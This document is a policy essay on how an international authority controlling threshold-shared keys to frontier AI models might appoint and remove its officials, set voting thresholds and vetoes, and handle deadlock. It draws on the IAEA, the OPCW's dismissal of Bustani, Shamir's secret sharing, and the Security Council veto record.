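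One advantage of the IAEA formula for a key authority is that it would keep the United States and China on the council for as long as they led the field, without naming them in the treaty. A new frontier state could also join them without an amendment. Lower-ranked states would have many grounds for disputing who gets a seat. The Netherlands, for example, builds no frontier models, but its company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so it could claim a seat much as Belgium did. Non-frontier states should also assume that they will still have the same share of seats decades later as they accept at the start.

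The Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference. According to Wasil and colleagues, the appointment needs a two-thirds majority on the Board, which can be hard to reach. In March 2009 the Board failed to agree on anyone. Yukiya Amano of Japan won that July with 23 votes, enough only because one government abstained. The Statute sets no limit on reappointment, and Sigvard Eklund of Sweden held the post for 20 years.

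### How the OPCW fills its Executive Council

The OPCW's Conference elects all 41 members of its Executive Council for two-year terms under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each region has a fixed number of seats, and some normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries in the region.

| Region | Seats | Of which for large chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
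| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Alternating between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | – |

States are therefore compared by the size of their chemical industry within each region, not across the world. An African state with a modest industry can take one of these seats if its neighbours' industries are smaller. This gives non-frontier regions a more secure place than the IAEA does, because no group of incumbents chooses members to sit alongside the elected ones.

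But a powerful state can lose its seat on the OPCW's council. Russia, which had declared the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons, stood for re-election in November 2023 and lost to other Eastern European candidates, including Ukraine. It stayed in the OPCW. A frontier state that lost its seat on a key authority's council would have more reason to leave, because the remaining council members could then vote on its models without it. The founders of a key authority would therefore probably choose something closer to the IAEA's formula, even if most states preferred the OPCW's.

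The Conference appoints the Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, on the Council's recommendation, so both bodies must agree on an appointment. The Convention does not state whether both must also agree on a removal, and this became important in 2002.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. Three years later the members reappointed him by acclamation for a second term, due to end in May 2005.

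*Judgment No. 2232* of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, describes what happened next. On 28 February 2002 the American representative criticised Bustani's management and asked him to resign, but he refused. On 21 March the United States put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of all the Council's members.

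The United States then called for a special session of the full Conference. It accused Bustani of poor financial management, lack of transparency, negligence and damage to staff morale, and he responded to the charges. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The only reason stated in the decision was a "lack of confidence" in him.

Bustani told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has long maintained that Washington wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Convention, which could have put OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for war. American officials denied this and cited his management instead. The tribunal did not rule on the motive, but it found that the Conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States.

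The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, because a Director-General is not a member of staff and the dismissal was a political decision by the organisation's highest body. On the substance, it argued that an organisation cannot function under a head whom its members do not trust. This last argument has some merit. As *Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, observes, the head of an international organisation is more than an employee, and governments can reasonably want someone they can work with in that role.

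The tribunal rejected the defence. It held that ending an international civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the reasons are political, and that it can be reviewed even if a plenary body voted for it. The tribunal reasoned that if members could dismiss a director at their "unfettered discretion", officials would be exposed to pressure and political change. Members could dismiss a director for grave misconduct, but only after a fair procedure before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not been given.

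The tribunal set aside Bustani's dismissal and ordered the OPCW to pay his salary up to May 2005, less any severance pay, plus 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. He had not asked for his job back. The money came from the organisation, so the state that had pressed for the dismissal suffered no penalty, and it had got the change of Director-General it wanted.

### Too easy or too hard to remove

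If a director can be dismissed as easily as Bustani was in 2002, every future director has a reason to keep the most powerful member happy. The effect would be hard to see, because no one would have to give the director an order. A director of a key authority who remembered Bustani's dismissal might take longer over an application that Washington or Beijing disliked.

Powerful states don't always win these disputes. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, who had disputed its claims about Iraqi nuclear weapons. Twelve of the Board's 35 votes could have blocked him, but the United States couldn't find them and gave up. The procedure was different from Bustani's case, since ElBaradei's term was ending and Bustani's was not. But ElBaradei kept his post mainly because enough governments were willing to support him openly. In Bustani's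 case 43 governments abstained, and legal protection matters most for officials who lack open support.

If directors could not be removed, however, a key holder might secretly copy a share or reject every application from one country and still keep the job. The tribunal's standard would allow dismissal in such cases, if the members could prove the misconduct. It would be less useful against a director who was honest but bad at the job. A director who repeatedly recommended dangerous releases on weak evidence might have committed no misconduct, and could stay until the term ended.

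Letting the council overturn a mistaken refusal or suspension without removing the director would resolve part of the dilemma. The members could then reserve dismissal for dishonesty, incapacity and refusal to carry out lawful decisions.

### What AI proposals say about appointment

Proposals for AI bodies tend to copy existing agencies or rely on existing institutions. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), published in TIME, argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü held Bustani's old job from 2010 to 2018. Governments that followed these precedents closely would also copy their lack of rules on dismissal.

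*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a council, consisting at first of only the United States and China, that would appoint the director for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall the director early. This openly acknowledges where power lies, but it gives the other members no say in who runs the body.

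*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes giving a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause dangerous development, which avoids the need to appoint a new director. These institutes already have staff who can test models, which would save years. But their heads answer to their own governments, and a new government can change an institute's purpose as well as its leadership. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission. If such institutes held key shares, national elections could change the key holders without any vote in the authority.

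Control over funding can matter as much as control over appointments. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes an international AI forum funded mostly by governments, with companies paying a minority of the budget so that the forum does not appear to belong to them. Each government's contribution would depend on its share of the votes. Relying mostly on government money protects the forum from companies but not from its largest members, which would have the most votes and could do the most damage by withholding money. An authority over model keys could reduce this risk by collecting several years' contributions in advance or by capping each state's share of the budget.

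### Which safeguards would have made a difference?

The tribunal cited fixed terms as one protection for a director's independence, but Bustani's fixed term did not protect him because nothing in the Convention prevented the members from ending it early. A renewable term also gives governments a second chance to apply pressure without breaking any rule. In 1996 the United States alone blocked a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali as UN Secretary-General. A single long term would remove that opportunity. Judges and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court normally serve nine years and cannot stand again. Nine years is a long time to keep a poor director in a field that moves as fast as AI, so six might be a better compromise.

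Staggered appointments would help protect a group of key holders, though they cannot protect a single director. Suppose seven people hold shares of a key, any five of them can use it, and one seat becomes vacant each year. A bloc that won every appointment would need three years before it could block a decision and five before it could use the key alone. If all seven seats were filled together, the bloc could gain both powers in a single round of appointments.

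The drawback of regular vacancies is that opponents can block appointments to fill them. The United States began blocking appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges were left to hear new appeals. A key authority could avoid this by having key holders stay in office until their successors take office, although a state that liked the current holders would then have a reason to block their replacements.

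How well a supermajority rule protects a leader from removal depends on how it treats abstentions. The Conference, which needed two-thirds of the votes cast, dismissed Bustani with 48 of 55 votes, or 87 percent, but those 48 were only 49 percent of the 98 governments that voted or abstained. The motion against him had failed in the Council in March because the Council counted all its members. The 17 votes in favor, out of 22 cast, would have been enough under the Conference's rule. Governments that fear a powerful state but do not want to help it often abstain, so a rule that ignores abstentions helps the powerful state. Removing a leader of a key authority should require two-thirds of all members of the body that votes.

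The rules should also require both layers to agree to a removal, as they must for an appointment. Otherwise a state that loses in one body could take the matter to the other, as the United States did within weeks in 2002.

Conflict-of-interest rules are easier to write for financial interests than for ambition. Key holders could disclose their investments, sell shares in AI companies, and stand aside when a former employer applies for a release. Banning them from working for a developer for several years after they leave would also help, though it would put off some good candidates.

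Governments can also influence a director through the prospect of another job. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of the next UN Secretary-General as critical for AI governance. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's serving Director General, was among the candidates. Any permanent member of the Security Council can block a candidate, and the IAEA regularly deals with matters in which those members have strong interests. This is a problem even if Grossi never softened a report, because other governments cannot easily tell whether he did. A key authority could bar its director from seeking another international post while in office.

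None of these rules would have given Bustani a fair hearing before he lost his job. The tribunal's judgment came 15 months after the vote, and a key authority could make many irreversible decisions in that time. Its treaty could separate suspension from dismissal. The council could suspend a director or key holder immediately, for perhaps 60 days, while a deputy chosen in advance took over. An independent panel would hear the case within that period, and the members could dismiss the person only if the panel found the charges proved. Under this arrangement, Bustani might still have had to step aside in April 2002, but the United States would have had to prove its charges to a panel it had not chosen.

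## How does a voting rule become a rule about keys?

A treaty can turn a voting rule into a rule about keys by giving each member one key share per vote and setting the threshold at the number of votes a decision needs. A group with too few votes then cannot use the key, even if it is willing to break the treaty. The match is imperfect because key shares have no equivalent of an abstention, and holders can withhold or combine their shares regardless of how the vote went. The effect of a failed vote also depends on what happens to a model when nobody acts.

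### How shares enforce a threshold

The standard method comes from Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*, which hides a key in a curve. For a threshold of two, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the key is 5 and the line is y = 5 + 3x. Three holders receive the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the key, 5, where x = 0. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can be drawn to any key. A threshold of three needs a parabola, and higher thresholds need more complicated curves. Real schemes use enormous whole numbers and arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number, so that every possible key looks equally likely to anyone with too few points.

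Ordinary locks can do the same job, but they are impractical. Shamir cites a puzzle in which a cabinet must open for any six of 11 scientists, but not for fewer than six. This takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, whereas with Shamir's method each keeps one number.

Weighted voting only requires giving some holders more than one share. In Shamir's example, a company's president has three shares, each vice-president has two and each executive has one. With a threshold of three shares, the president can sign a cheque alone, but an executive needs two more shares from colleagues.

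The threshold also determines who can block a decision. If k of n shares are needed, a bloc can stop one by withholding enough shares to leave fewer than k, which takes at least n − k + 1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the number as n − k, which is one too few. If a key needs five of seven shares, for example, a state that negotiated for two because of that formula would have no veto, because the other five are enough.

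The number of shares needed to act and the number needed to block always add up to one more than the total number of shares. If seven holders have one share each and the threshold is four, any four can act and any four can block. With a threshold of five, any three can block, and with a threshold of seven, any one can. If the threshold is half the shares or fewer, two separate groups can act independently, and chips could receive two contradictory orders that are both valid.

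A lost share works like a permanent refusal. After one loss, the five-of-seven key needs five of the remaining six shares, so two holders can block it. After three losses, nobody can use it. Shamir recommends a threshold just above half for robustness. A four-of-seven key survives the loss of three shares, and a thief with three shares learns nothing about the key. A key authority that wanted a larger majority for releases would also have to accept a greater risk of locking itself out.

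### What one step in the threshold can do

A member's number of shares is a poor guide to its power. Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, hold 4, 3, 2 and 1 shares of a key, and they need a threshold number of shares to act. The Banzhaf index measures each state's power by how often it is decisive. A state is decisive in a combination that meets the threshold if the others would fall short without it. Its index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all four states.

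| States that agree | Shares | Decisive if 6 needed | Decisive if 7 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C | 6 | A, C | Cannot act |
| A, B, C | 9 | A | A, B |
| A, B, D | 8 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C, D | 7 | A, C | A, C, D |
| B, C, D | 6 | B, C, D | Cannot act |
| A, B, C, D | 10 | Nobody | A |

At a threshold of six, A is decisive five times, B and C three times each, and D once. The total is 12, so their Banzhaf indices are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has one more share than C but no more power, because either can reach the threshold with A alone, and any group without A needs both.

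At a threshold of seven, the counts are 5, 3, 1 and 1, so the Banzhaf indices become 5/10, 3/10, 1/10 and 1/10. C now has no more power than D, although it holds twice as many shares. The new threshold might look like a technicality in a negotiation, but it cuts C's index from 25 percent to 10 percent.

A has also gained a veto, because the other three hold six shares between them, which is no longer enough. The index doesn't show this clearly, since A is decisive five times in both cases. *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2014) uses a separate measure of blocking power, the chance that a member could reverse a decision that would otherwise pass. For A, this rises from five in seven to five in five, which means a veto.

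The index treats every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic if A and B are rivals. It is most useful while states are drafting a treaty, before anyone knows who will side with whom. *Models and reality* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2002) objects that almost all such models leave out abstention. This omission is a serious fault in a model of the Security Council, but it matters less for a key, because a holder either delivers a share or does not.

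### The Security Council's rule in shares

The UN Security Council has 15 members and needs nine votes to pass a resolution. Article 27 of the UN Charter, quoted on the United Nations' *Voting System* page, requires those nine to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), except on procedural matters. A key that follows this rule would therefore need the shares of all five permanent members plus those of any four elected members. If any nine members could use the key together, nine of the ten elected members could use it against the wishes of all five permanent members.

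Felsenthal and Machover show how to get this result with weights. Each elected member gets one share and each permanent member gets x shares. Four permanent members and all ten elected members must fall short, so the threshold must exceed 4x + 10. All five permanent members and four elected members must succeed, so the threshold can be at most 5x + 4. Both conditions hold only if x is greater than 6. If x is 7, the threshold is 39 of 45 shares. The blocking formula gives 45 − 39 + 1 = 7 shares, so one permanent member or seven elected members can block.

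Alternatively, a designer could require two keys, one split five-of-five among the permanent members and the other four-of-ten among the rest. In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons describes similar arrangements for treaty-controlled actions, in which each nation has its own team and no team can stand in for another. Each team can also have an internal rule, such as requiring two officials to act together.

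Neither version can handle abstention. The Charter's wording suggests that permanent members must vote in favour, but since 1946 the Council has not treated their abstentions as vetoes. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*, rejecting South Africa's argument that the Council's request for the opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. A permanent member can therefore let a resolution pass without supporting it. If that member held a share of a key and abstained by delivering nothing, the key would stay unusable.

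However the shares are divided, the device that combines them cannot distinguish an abstention from a veto. Suppose nine elected members of the Security Council deliver their shares and no permanent member does. Under the Council's rule, the resolution passes if all five permanent members abstained and fails if any of them voted against it, but the device receives the same nine shares in both cases.

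A simple key scheme would bring back the voting rule as written in the Charter, which would shift a good deal of power to the permanent members. Under that rule, Felsenthal and Machover give each permanent member 16.7 percent of the voting power and each elected member 1.7 percent. Under the rule as practised, the figures are 10.4 and 4.8 percent, so elected members would lose about two-thirds of their power. The second pair of figures assumes that permanent members are equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, which Felsenthal and Machover admit is debatable.

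Members could be required to sign their abstentions. A programmable device could then require nine "yes" signatures, and either a "yes" or an "abstain" signature from every permanent member. A permanent member could still block by not replying. The treaty could count silence as abstention after a deadline, but then anyone able to cut a permanent member's communications could take away its veto.

### Keys that sign rules for chips

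The most detailed analysis of voting rules for AI hardware is an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie. In that analysis, governments would use their keys to sign rules for AI chips, not to decrypt model weights. *Thetacrypt* (2025), a paper on software for shared keys, calls these two functions threshold signatures and threshold decryption. The number of key holders needed to block an action is calculated the same way for both.

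In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, with smaller states perhaps sharing a seat, and every approver must sign a new rule. Unanimity makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. It also lets the approver least worried about a danger decide how much risk everyone bears, because any new restriction needs its consent. If a key authority required unanimity for releases, the model would stay locked unless everyone agreed, so the decision would instead fall to the most cautious member or the one most hostile to the applicant.

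The alternative is a supermajority vote, in which states have different numbers of votes and large multinational companies possibly have some too. Aarne and Petrie warn that the others could then combine against a major state that lacked enough votes to block. They might slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, or force it to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on enough votes to block, which would in effect make them approvers. Aarne and Petrie also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule one state, to prevent too much concentration of power. States might agree to this if they were unsure which of them would end up isolated. The United States and China can probably guess which states would be isolated, so this argument is more likely to persuade the other states.

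Each set of rules would expire, for instance after three months, and a chip whose rules had expired would lock. Without expiry, a state could delay installing a strict new rule while its rivals obeyed it. But expiry also gives every approver the power to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign any new rules. In the worst case, a state that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and be the only one left with working hardware.

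To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough, an approver could cheat by joining the others in signing a stricter rule, then secretly extending the old one for some of its own data centres. The chips there would keep following the old rule, with no way to detect the new one. Requiring two signatures out of three would make this harder, but two approvers could then withhold an extension to extract concessions from the third.

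The other remedies are technical. Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, although a government could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Each approver's signing key could also sit in a sealed device that numbers its signatures and cannot sign two conflicting orders, though nobody has yet worked out the details. A key authority that issued renewals would need something similar, because holders could otherwise vote to suspend a model and quietly sign a renewal for a favoured user.

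Deadlock would do less harm if chips with expired rules fell back on a limited set of permitted uses. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline ruleset to a "bill of rights", since small computations would always be possible and no majority could completely suppress small models. States might give up a veto more readily if they kept this minimum after losing a vote. But major states would probably not accept a baseline that kept them out of frontier research indefinitely, and engineers would find a baseline very difficult to build into early chips. A key authority could offer a simpler version, in which existing users kept an approved model in a controlled deployment while the members argued about its successor.

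Members might also want to limit what later majorities can do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows different kinds of update to require different approvers, and allows an update to change how chips accept later updates. The second feature is risky because a temporary majority could raise the threshold to protect its own decisions from repeal. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring any change of threshold to meet both the old and new thresholds.

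Limits on the content of rules are harder. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write precise code to stop future rules from favouring particular states. They think a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, would be easier to build. It would protect users from later abuse, but members could not tighten the rules after discovering a new danger or make owners install a security fix.

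### When votes and shares come apart

A vote creates a legal duty, but states that hold shares of a key may be able to defy it. Suppose a council of seven states decides by simple majority, each state holds one share, and five shares are needed to unlock a model. If four states vote for release and three against, the release is lawful, but the three can block it by withholding their shares. If only three shares were needed, three states that lost a vote could release a model the majority had voted to keep locked. Requiring four shares, the same number as a majority of votes, solves this in principle, but a state can still change its mind between the vote and the delivery of its share.

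Giving the shares to separate key holders, who act on the council's orders, does not guarantee obedience either. A court can order a holder to deliver a share, and the authority can dismiss one who refuses, but the holder can still withhold the share. The remaining holders could issue a replacement only if enough of them cooperated to use the key without the missing share. Replacing a holder therefore helps with later decisions more than with the one in dispute.

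Holders might also combine their shares without being ordered to. Simmons designed a safeguard against this for nuclear missiles. In one example, 12 officers at a missile battery hold shares that are useless in normal times, even if all 12 conspire. When tension rises, their commander sends one more piece of information that lets any two officers launch. If the commander later withdraws permission, the launch code changes, so the old piece no longer works. A council could keep a similar activating piece and send it to the key holders only after a lawful vote. This would prevent the holders from acting on their own, but whoever kept the piece for the council would gain a veto.

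These schemes can also fail when the key is used. In Shamir's company, a machine rebuilds the signing key for each cheque and then destroys it, so everyone has to trust that the machine keeps no copy. *Thetacrypt* describes threshold decryption, in which each holder does part of the calculation with their own share and software combines the partial results, so nobody needs to assemble the full key. But the result is a readable model, which a dishonest operator could still copy unless it stayed inside secure hardware.

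Former holders are also a risk. Shamir's method allows an authority to issue new shares of the same key that do not combine with the old ones. But five former holders of a five-of-seven key could still rebuild it if they had all kept their old shares. After a large turnover, the authority would have to encrypt the model again under a new key and delete every copy of the old file, and that deletion would be very hard to verify.

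Penalties might deter holders from conspiring. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, studied committees that hold a shared key to conceal blockchain transactions until their order is fixed. If enough members act together, they can sell a trader early access to the transactions. If one key protects 20 rounds of transactions, each worth one unit to the sellers, a single sale at the start can bring in 20 units, so the total penalty must be at least 20. If anything the sellers can leak works for only one round, a total penalty of one is enough. With a five-of-seven key and equal penalties, each holder would have to risk losing four units in the first case and a fifth of a unit in the second.

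This is a strong argument for giving each model its own key. But Lin and colleagues point out that new keys achieve little if the holders' shares or devices can also open later models. Preventing holders from copying a share out of its device is not enough, because they could sell the device.

The deterrent is weaker against governments. Lin and colleagues assume that a leak becomes public and that the leakers lose their place on the committee. If the chance of catching them is one in four, the fine has to be four times as large. A group of intelligence agencies that secretly combined their shares to copy a rival's best model might never be caught, and the model could be worth more to them than any fine a treaty body could collect.

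Signing keys also depend on the chips to enforce the rules. Ansari notes that putting enforcement in a single guarantee processor makes it easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. A state that found a flaw in the processor could evade the rules and, if repairs required unanimity, block the repair by withholding its signature.

### Whom a deadlock favours

The effect of a blocking minority depends on the default outcome. Suppose a model is already in use and the authority's key needs five of seven members' shares. Any three members can shut the model down if its licence expires unless the members renew it, or keep it running if the licence continues until the members revoke it.

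The outcome of a Security Council vote on 17 September 2026 depended on a default of this kind. The United States had drafted a resolution to extend the mandate of the experts monitoring sanctions on Iran (China Daily, *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN*, 2026). *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (Massoud, 2026) reported 11 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. That was more than the nine votes required, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. Because the mandate would expire unless extended, blocking the extension was enough to end it. Had the mandate continued until the Council ended it, they would have needed a resolution of their own, which the United States could have vetoed.

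| Decision | If the members deadlock | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| First release of a model | It stays locked | Opponents of release, and the developer if it can use the model internally |
| Renewal of an expiring licence | The model stops | Any bloc able to withhold renewal |
| Revocation of an open-ended licence | The model keeps running | Its users and their allies |

Keeping a new model locked does not affect everyone equally, even though it looks like the cautious default. The laboratory that trained the model could still use it internally, so a deadlock over release could let a frontier state benefit from the model while non-frontier states waited.

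Aarne and Petrie suggest a different default for licences to operate chips. A signature from any one of several major states would be enough, so a chip would shut down only if all of them refused to sign. This would protect users from a hostile coalition, but it would also let one friendly government keep a dangerous model running on their chips.

A key authority could choose a different threshold for each decision. With seven shares, it might require five for a first release but only three to extend an existing licence by 60 days. Five members would then have to refuse an extension before a hospital lost access to its model. The treaty would need to cap the number of extensions, or three members could keep a dangerous model running forever. Once the extensions ran out, a full renewal would need five shares again, and any three members could shut the model down by refusing.

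## Would a Security Council-style veto make its decisions credible?

A veto would probably make an authority over AI model keys credible to the states that held the veto, because other members could not outvote them on matters they considered vital. It would do much less to make the authority credible to everyone else. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council cast 323 vetoes between 1946 and October 2026, often to shield themselves or their friends. A draft treaty from November 2025 would give similar power over AI to two states, the United States and China.

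### Why states accept a veto, and who pays for it

The great powers made the veto a condition of founding the United Nations. Its predecessor, the League of Nations, had let every member of its council block action, and it faltered without the United States, which never joined. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) traces the new rule to a February 1945 agreement at Yalta, where the Americans, British and Soviets reserved the blocking power for the strongest states. Smaller states complained that this violated the equality of states and would write the 1945 balance of power into the Charter. Tom Connally, an American senator, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and then tore up his copy of the draft.

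The governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference argued that they could not be expected to accept a duty to keep the peace if it meant acting on decisions they had opposed. A frontier state would have a similar worry about a key authority. It would be placing models that its companies had spent billions on, and that its armed forces might rely on, under a body that included its main rival. If that body decided by majority, the state would have to guess how the other members would vote over the coming decades.

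Other members have a reason to accept the veto too. Suppose a council without one voted 13 to 1 to shut down a Chinese model and China refused. The council would have no peaceful way to make China comply, and China could leave the agreement and keep its models. A veto would have let China block the order, so the council would not have issued one it could not enforce.

The drawback of a veto is that the rules would no longer bind the states most able to do harm. If the United States and China had vetoes, the authority could lock a French model over French objections, but it would need American consent to suspend an American one.

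Deadlock also hurts people who had no part in it, such as the Sahrawis, who had no vote when the Security Council voted on its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara on 30 October 2026. Morocco annexed the territory in 1975, and the Polisario Front claims it for the Sahrawi people. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reported that the American draft would have endorsed Moroccan sovereignty and ended the mission in April 2027. It won 11 votes, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026), but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then failed, with three votes for, one against and 11 abstentions. The mandate ran out the next day, although both drafts would have kept the mission going for at least six months.

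A state can also use its veto to retaliate over an unrelated dispute. In January 1999 Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Four weeks later China vetoed an extension of the UN peacekeeping force in Macedonia, though 13 of the Council's 15 members supported the extension. China said the country no longer needed the force. In a key authority, a frontier state could block a foreign hospital's licence because of a tariff dispute and claim that its concern was safety.

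### Release, refusal, sanctions and appointments

A key authority could give its members a veto over some decisions and not others.

A veto over release lets one member keep a model locked. This is the easiest veto to defend, because a refusal can be reversed. It is also easy to abuse, since a government that wants to hold back a competitor can claim to be worried about biological weapons and keep its evidence secret.

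A veto over refusals would let one member stop the authority from rejecting an application. This has no effect if models stay locked until they are approved, but if applications are approved automatically after a deadline, one government friendly to the applicant could get any model released. Frontier states would probably care more about a veto over suspensions, which would let each of them keep its own models running after everyone else had decided they were dangerous.

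If some members could veto sanctions, the authority could punish a state for breaking the agreement only if that state had neither a veto nor an ally with one. Other governments would know this when they joined, and would have less reason to obey rules that the strongest states could ignore.

A veto over appointments takes effect before the authority decides anything. Candidates who have annoyed a veto holder may never reach a vote, and the post may stay empty if the members cannot agree. The Security Council chooses its candidate for Secretary-General in private, and the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) omits vetoes cast in that process because the details rarely become public. Non-frontier states might likewise never learn why a good candidate for director was dropped.

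A frontier state might therefore insist on a veto over releases but agree to give up its veto over sanctions. In 1946, the United States asked the Soviet Union to make the same concession on sanctions.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no state could veto it.

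The veto ban was largely Baruch's addition. The earlier American study that the plan drew on had relied on warning time instead. Under its proposal, if a state seized the authority's plants, other states would notice and could respond before it had a bomb.

Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that by December Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. Even so, on 30 December the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report that included the ban on vetoes over punishment. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

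Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had opened that meeting with three objections, which the Australians cabled home in *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* (1946). He said that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come before any system of control. Soviet delegates later put the point about the veto more bluntly, complaining that the plan would create a trust dominated by the United States, which could always count on a majority, according to an official account from the National Library of New Zealand.

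The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* gives that veto as the reason the plan was never adopted. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947. By then the plan had no real chance of being adopted, according to the US Department of Energy's *International Control*, although token debate continued into 1948.

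The Soviet Union had reason to fear being outvoted, since the commission had just voted ten to nothing without Soviet support. China might have the same fear about a key authority full of American allies. But letting the Soviet Union keep its veto probably would not have saved the plan. It was racing to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and it also objected to the United States keeping its bombs while the controls were set up. The episode is good evidence that a power expecting to lose most votes will not give up its veto over punishment, but much weaker evidence that such a power would join if it could keep one.

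### The Security Council's record

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026. The table adds the three cast since then, two on Iran in September and one on Western Sahara in October. It leaves out two vetoes of candidates for Secretary-General, because no official record identifies who cast them.

| Permanent member | Vetoes on UN membership | Vetoes on other matters | Total | Since 1990 |
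|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 51 | 107 | 158 | 44 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 21 | 23 | 20 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| All five | 60 | 263 | 323 | 91 |

Together these vetoes blocked 267 proposals. The veto's true effect is larger, because governments often drop or weaken a draft when a permanent member threatens to veto it. Security Council Report calls this the "pocket veto" and says it is very hard to document. The count also omits drafts that fail for lack of support. For example, only three members voted for the Russian draft on Western Sahara, so the United States did not need to veto it.

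The veto has mostly served the side that expected to be outvoted. The Soviet Union used it heavily in the UN's first two decades, when most members leaned towards the West. The United States first used it in March 1970, after decolonisation had changed the UN's membership.

This is roughly what the founders intended, but permanent members have also used the veto to protect their friends. The United States has most often used its veto on behalf of Israel. Russia has blocked 18 drafts on Syria since 2011. Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. In an authority over AI model keys, an American or Chinese veto would probably come to cover the models of allies and good customers too.

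Permanent members cast 47 vetoes between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years, according to Security Council Report. France and Britain have cast none since December 1989, which suggests that a state can hold a veto for decades without using it. But they may have had less need for it, since the United States often votes to protect the same interests.

In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the General Assembly tried to discourage vetoes. Resolution 76/262 requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the subject. The state that cast the veto goes to the front of the speakers' list. It does not have to explain itself, but Security Council Report found that every vetoing state had chosen to speak. The Assembly had held 13 of these debates by the end of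 2025.

The General Assembly debates now required after each veto have produced a public record of reasons, but they do not seem to have deterred vetoes. In 2024, the second full year of the new procedure, permanent members vetoed seven drafts, the most since 1986.

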